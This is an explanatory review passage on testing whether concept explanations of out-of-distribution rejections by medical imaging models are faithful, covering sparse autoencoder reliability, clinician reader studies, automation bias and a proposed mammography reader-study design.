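The most direct test of reliability is to train the SAE again. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* trained five SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. The study removed a feature from one SAE, separately removed its closest match in another, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first change. By this fairly generous standard, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed in three settings. No pairs passed when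 the study shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions, so chance matches don't explain these results. In the weakest setting, only 50 of 640 features had the same effect in all four other SAEs.

A close match in direction was not enough, because two features can point the same way but activate on different parts of an image. In the weakest setting, 208 of 512 pairs with similar directions failed. The claim that "removing the contrast feature undoes the rejection" could therefore be true with one SAE but not another. A tester should repeat the edit with several SAEs and report how often the result holds.

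### When internal and image-level tests disagree

In the running example, correcting the contrast of the 240 mammograms themselves got only six more accepted than the sham edit did. Resetting the low-contrast reading inside the network got 150 accepted. The two tests change different things, so both results could be correct.

| Reset inside the network | Edit to the image | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
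| Score falls | Score falls | Low contrast contributed to the rejection |
| Score falls | No change beyond the sham | The direction carries something besides contrast, or the reset produced unrealistic activations |
| No change beyond the controls | Score falls | Contrast reaches the detector by other directions, or the image edit changed something the sham missed |
| No change beyond the controls | No change beyond the sham | Neither test supports low contrast as a cause |

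Before choosing the second row, the tester should measure the concept's reading after the image edit. If correcting the pixels lowers the reading from 7 to about 2, the correction worked and the concept reader detected the change. The internal reset must then have had a larger effect because of something else along *c*, perhaps the text label. If the reading stays near 7 although the measured contrast is now normal, the concept reader is tracking something other than contrast.

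The third row is plausible even with a good concept vector. Bareeva and colleagues added light reflections to skin photographs and compared the resulting change in activations with their concept vectors. The average cosine was 0.62 for their best vector and 0.33 for a common type of vector trained on ordinary examples. At a cosine of 0.62, the vector accounts for only 38% of the squared size of the change. A detector may well respond to the rest, which lies along other directions.

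Gu and colleagues feed edited activations to a decoder that turns them back into an image, so a person can check whether the "contrast" feature changes contrast or a label in the corner. They also showed these images to a language model, which had to predict which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. On one set of bird photographs, adding the decoded images to examples with high and low activity raised the model's accuracy from 73.0% to 74.8%. On ImageNet, with the same image network, accuracy fell slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%. Because the decoder learned from real images, it may also render an unrealistic edit as something more familiar.

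A tester can connect the two tests more directly by splitting the effect of the image edit. Correcting a mammogram's contrast changes its activations by a vector, and subtracting the change due to the sham edit leaves the change due to contrast. If that remaining vector has length 10 and a cosine of 0.62 with *c*, its components are 6.2 along *c* and 7.8 perpendicular to it. The tester adds each component separately to the original activations and recomputes the score. If only the perpendicular component lowers the score, the detector responds to contrast, but the explanation's concept vector misses the part of the contrast change that lowers the score.

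## What clinicians' judgements can and cannot validate

A radiologist who reviews the 240 mammograms rejected for "low contrast" might agree with the explanation for 228 of them (95%), even though correcting the contrast of those images got only six more accepted than a sham edit did. Both results can be right, because she judged whether the images look low in contrast, while the edit tested whether low contrast affected the detector's score.

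### What an expert can check

Radiologists can see whether an image has low contrast, and having several of them judge it separately shows how repeatable that judgement is. For visible concepts, their judgements are a good test of the concept reader. But each radiologist compares the image with those seen in her career, which may differ from the training data.

A clinician can judge whether a feature's name fits by looking at the images that activate it most, as the expert who reviewed the CAPS features did. Her answer depends on which images she sees, so she could easily approve the name "pleural effusion" for a feature that responds to portable X-ray machines.

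A radiologist knows that low contrast can hide a small mass and that a text label in the corner can't, but a network may have trouble with different images than a person does. Purple ink made Anthony and colleagues' classifiers much less accurate, though a dermatologist could presumably still read most of those lesions. An expert's opinion that a concept matters is a good reason to count the classifier's errors on images with that concept, but it isn't a substitute for counting them.

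Clinicians cannot tell by looking at an image what caused its out-of-distribution score. Suppose two detectors reject the same mammogram, which has low contrast and a text label. One detector responds to the contrast and the other to the label, but the explanation given for both rejections is "low contrast". A radiologist sees the same image and the same words both times, so she has no basis for approving one explanation and not the other. More experience or a larger panel would not help. She could learn the cause by watching the score while someone edits the contrast, but then the evidence would come from the edit rather than from her clinical judgement.

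Studies of explanations still often measure whether users approve of them. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists staged lung cancer with a simulated AI system. They were more willing to adopt the system when it gave concept explanations, or either of two other kinds, than when it gave none. This is useful for product design, but a well-written false explanation might have had the same effect. In the factory-inspection study by Stropeni and colleagues, people rated another system's explanations fully helpful slightly more often than CONVAD's (59.2% against 55.6%), although the other system's explanations misled them almost four times as often.

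### Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong diagnoses?

Most controlled studies with clinicians test explanations of diagnoses rather than rejections, but they are still the best available evidence on whether an explanation helps people notice that a model is wrong.

The best-known study is a randomised one by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with AI predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing what the model had used.

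| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Baseline accuracy was 73%. With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study could not establish that they helped. The researchers had tried to make the bias easy to spot. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice. One biased model relied on signs such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

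*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024) assessed the correctness of the advice and the explanation separately. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice came with no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. Three radiologists had rated how clinically accurate each explanation was, not how faithful it was to the model.

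Averaged over all the images, accuracy was about the same in the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, people were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations alone than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. True statements about an X-ray can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. When the written explanation was among the more accurate ones, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with wrong advice than when they had no explanation.

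The combination did help when good explanations came with correct advice and poor ones with wrong advice, raising accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. (The paper also gives 4.3 points for what seems to be the same comparison.) Participants nevertheless preferred written explanations alone. They thought the model that gave heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the one that gave written explanations, although the two were equally accurate.

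Other studies are more favourable to explanations. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that visual explanations improved diagnoses by doctors who were not radiologists. In a study described in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists did best when GPT-4's advice came with step-by-step reasoning, even though the researchers had not removed its errors. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) found a benefit among 4,302 people recruited online, who sorted written radiology reports into normal and abnormal.

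*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. For each outcome, the table covers the studies that measured it explicitly. "Safety" means whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
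|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The results for safety are much less encouraging than the rest, and come from only six studies. In one of them, clinicians followed 86% of deliberately wrong predictions. The two successful studies used designs intended to counter over-reliance, one by adding friction to the decision and the other by presenting contrasting explanations.

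Some of the reported improvements in clinicians' decisions may come from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. The review counts as an improvement a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy in reading brain MRI scans rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. Predictions alone had already raised it to 87.7%, and the further gain from heatmaps was not statistically significant. In another study, 45 physicians in a working emergency department did not change their diagnoses when given a model with explanations.

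Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, only six of which used concept explanations. In the largest one described, 46 clinicians at six hospitals found explanations based on outlined structures useful in 72.4% of fetal ultrasound cases. The reviewers think concept and example-based explanations look more promising than heatmaps for decisions, but they rated 31 of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, and the median study had ten clinicians.

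Pathology has less evidence of this kind. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* notes that most studies reporting better accuracy with AI did not analyse whether pathologists kept their independent judgement when the model was wrong.

Explanations have to overcome clinicians' strong tendency to follow AI suggestions, even wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Together, these studies suggest that ordinary explanations seldom help clinicians catch wrong outputs, and that fluent written explanations can make clinicians accept more wrong outputs.

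### When the system withholds its answer

A rejection should avoid this problem by hiding the doubtful answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians, again with cases of respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to do harm.

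For the conditions with such predictions, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered only part of the loss, and it led clinicians to leave significantly more conditions untreated that needed treatment than they did without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the system had found nothing, although everyone in that group had first ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not mean this.

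The study didn't tell clinicians why a prediction was withheld, so it can't show whether a reason such as "low contrast" would have made the undertreatment better or worse. Its system was also far more selective than most real detectors, because it used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct, compared with 80% for scanner B in the running example.

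The wording of the message matters too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people looked for animals in camera-trap photographs. Telling them that the AI had deferred and showing them its prediction had separate effects on their accuracy. A study of explained rejections would therefore have to keep the rest of the message the same.

### Why detector explanations are hard to test on people

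Choi and colleagues call a user study "the ultimate way" to evaluate explanations, but say that one is harder to do for detectors than for classifiers. People can decide in advance which concepts should matter to a classifier and compare those with the explanation. To evaluate a detector's explanation, they have to judge whether an image falls within the concepts' natural range, which they can learn only from the few examples a study has time to show.

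A radiologist can list the signs of a malignant mass before she sees any explanation, but she can't work out the range of contrast in 50,000 training mammograms from seeing four of them. A measurement such as "lower contrast than 98% of the training images" would help her judge whether the image differs from the training data, but not whether that difference caused the rejection.

No published study appears to have tested explanations of OOD rejections on clinicians since then. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) scores an input by its distance from altered versions that the classifier would label differently, uses those versions as the explanation, and illustrates them with a case study. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) leaves for future work a study of whether uncertainty flags change how neuroradiologists review scans. The closest is Stropeni and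 colleagues' study of 32 participants, but all of them saw explanations, so it can compare systems with one another but can't show that any explanation was better than none.

### A reader study for explained rejections

A study could avoid Choi and colleagues' difficulty by having readers decide whether to override the rejection and use the withheld diagnosis, rather than asking them to assess the detector. Overriding is correct if the diagnosis is right, and keeping the rejection is correct if the diagnosis is wrong.

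Suppose a detector has rejected 400 mammograms from a held-out scanner, and edits with sham controls have established the cause of each rejection. A text label caused 300 rejections and blur caused 100. Biopsies and follow-up show that the classifier was wrong on 45 of the label images (15%) and 35 of the blur images (35%). The study uses 160 images, made up of all 80 with wrong diagnoses and a random quarter of the 320 with right ones. In this sample, about two-thirds of the blur images have wrong diagnoses, compared with about two-fifths of the label images. Balancing right and wrong diagnoses *within* each cause would be a mistake, because even a perfectly faithful explanation would then carry no information about errors.

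Each rejection notice has three versions:

- **True:** the notice names the cause that the edits established.
- **False:** the notice names something just as visible that the edits showed had no effect, such as low contrast.
- **Absent:** the notice gives no reason.

The false reason has to name something visible in the image, or the radiologists could dismiss it just by looking. Each of the thirty radiologists reads all 160 images once, and the versions rotate so that ten radiologists see each version of each image. They know that some reasons may be wrong, but not which ones, and they do not see the detector's score or the scanner's name.

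For each image, the radiologist records her own diagnosis, reads the notice and decides whether to override. She sees the classifier's answer only after deciding, and then gives a final diagnosis. If she saw the answer first, she could override whenever it matched her own diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping a similar record of first and final decisions, so that changes from right to wrong are as visible as corrections.

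The results should separately report the share of right diagnoses released and the share of wrong ones held back, because a radiologist who overrode every rejection among the original 400 images would be correct 80% of the time without reading any of the notices. Missed cancers and false alarms need separate counts too. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) warns that changes in opposite directions can leave average agreement almost the same, and that a reader and an AI can agree when both are wrong.

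The correct diagnoses must also come from a source independent of the classifier's training labels. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found that changing the reference standard led to different conclusions from the same participants, images and AI outputs. The participants were adolescents, but the same problem would arise with radiologists.

With 1,600 decisions per version, the difference between two versions would have a margin of about ±3.5 points if the decisions were independent, and a wider one in practice. Knowing the true cause of a rejection can help a radiologist only to the extent that the cause predicts errors. A radiologist who used only the true causes, overriding for labels and not for blur, would be correct on 99 of the 160 images (62%), compared with 50% for guessing. She would do better by also using what she sees in the image.

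If true reasons lead to better decisions than both false reasons and none, faithfulness has practical value. If true and false reasons help equally, the benefit probably comes from something else, such as clinicians looking more closely at the image. If false reasons do worse than none, a hospital would be safer showing only "rejected" until someone has tested the stated causes. If true reasons make no difference, they may still faithfully describe a cause of rejection that has little to do with whether the diagnosis is right.
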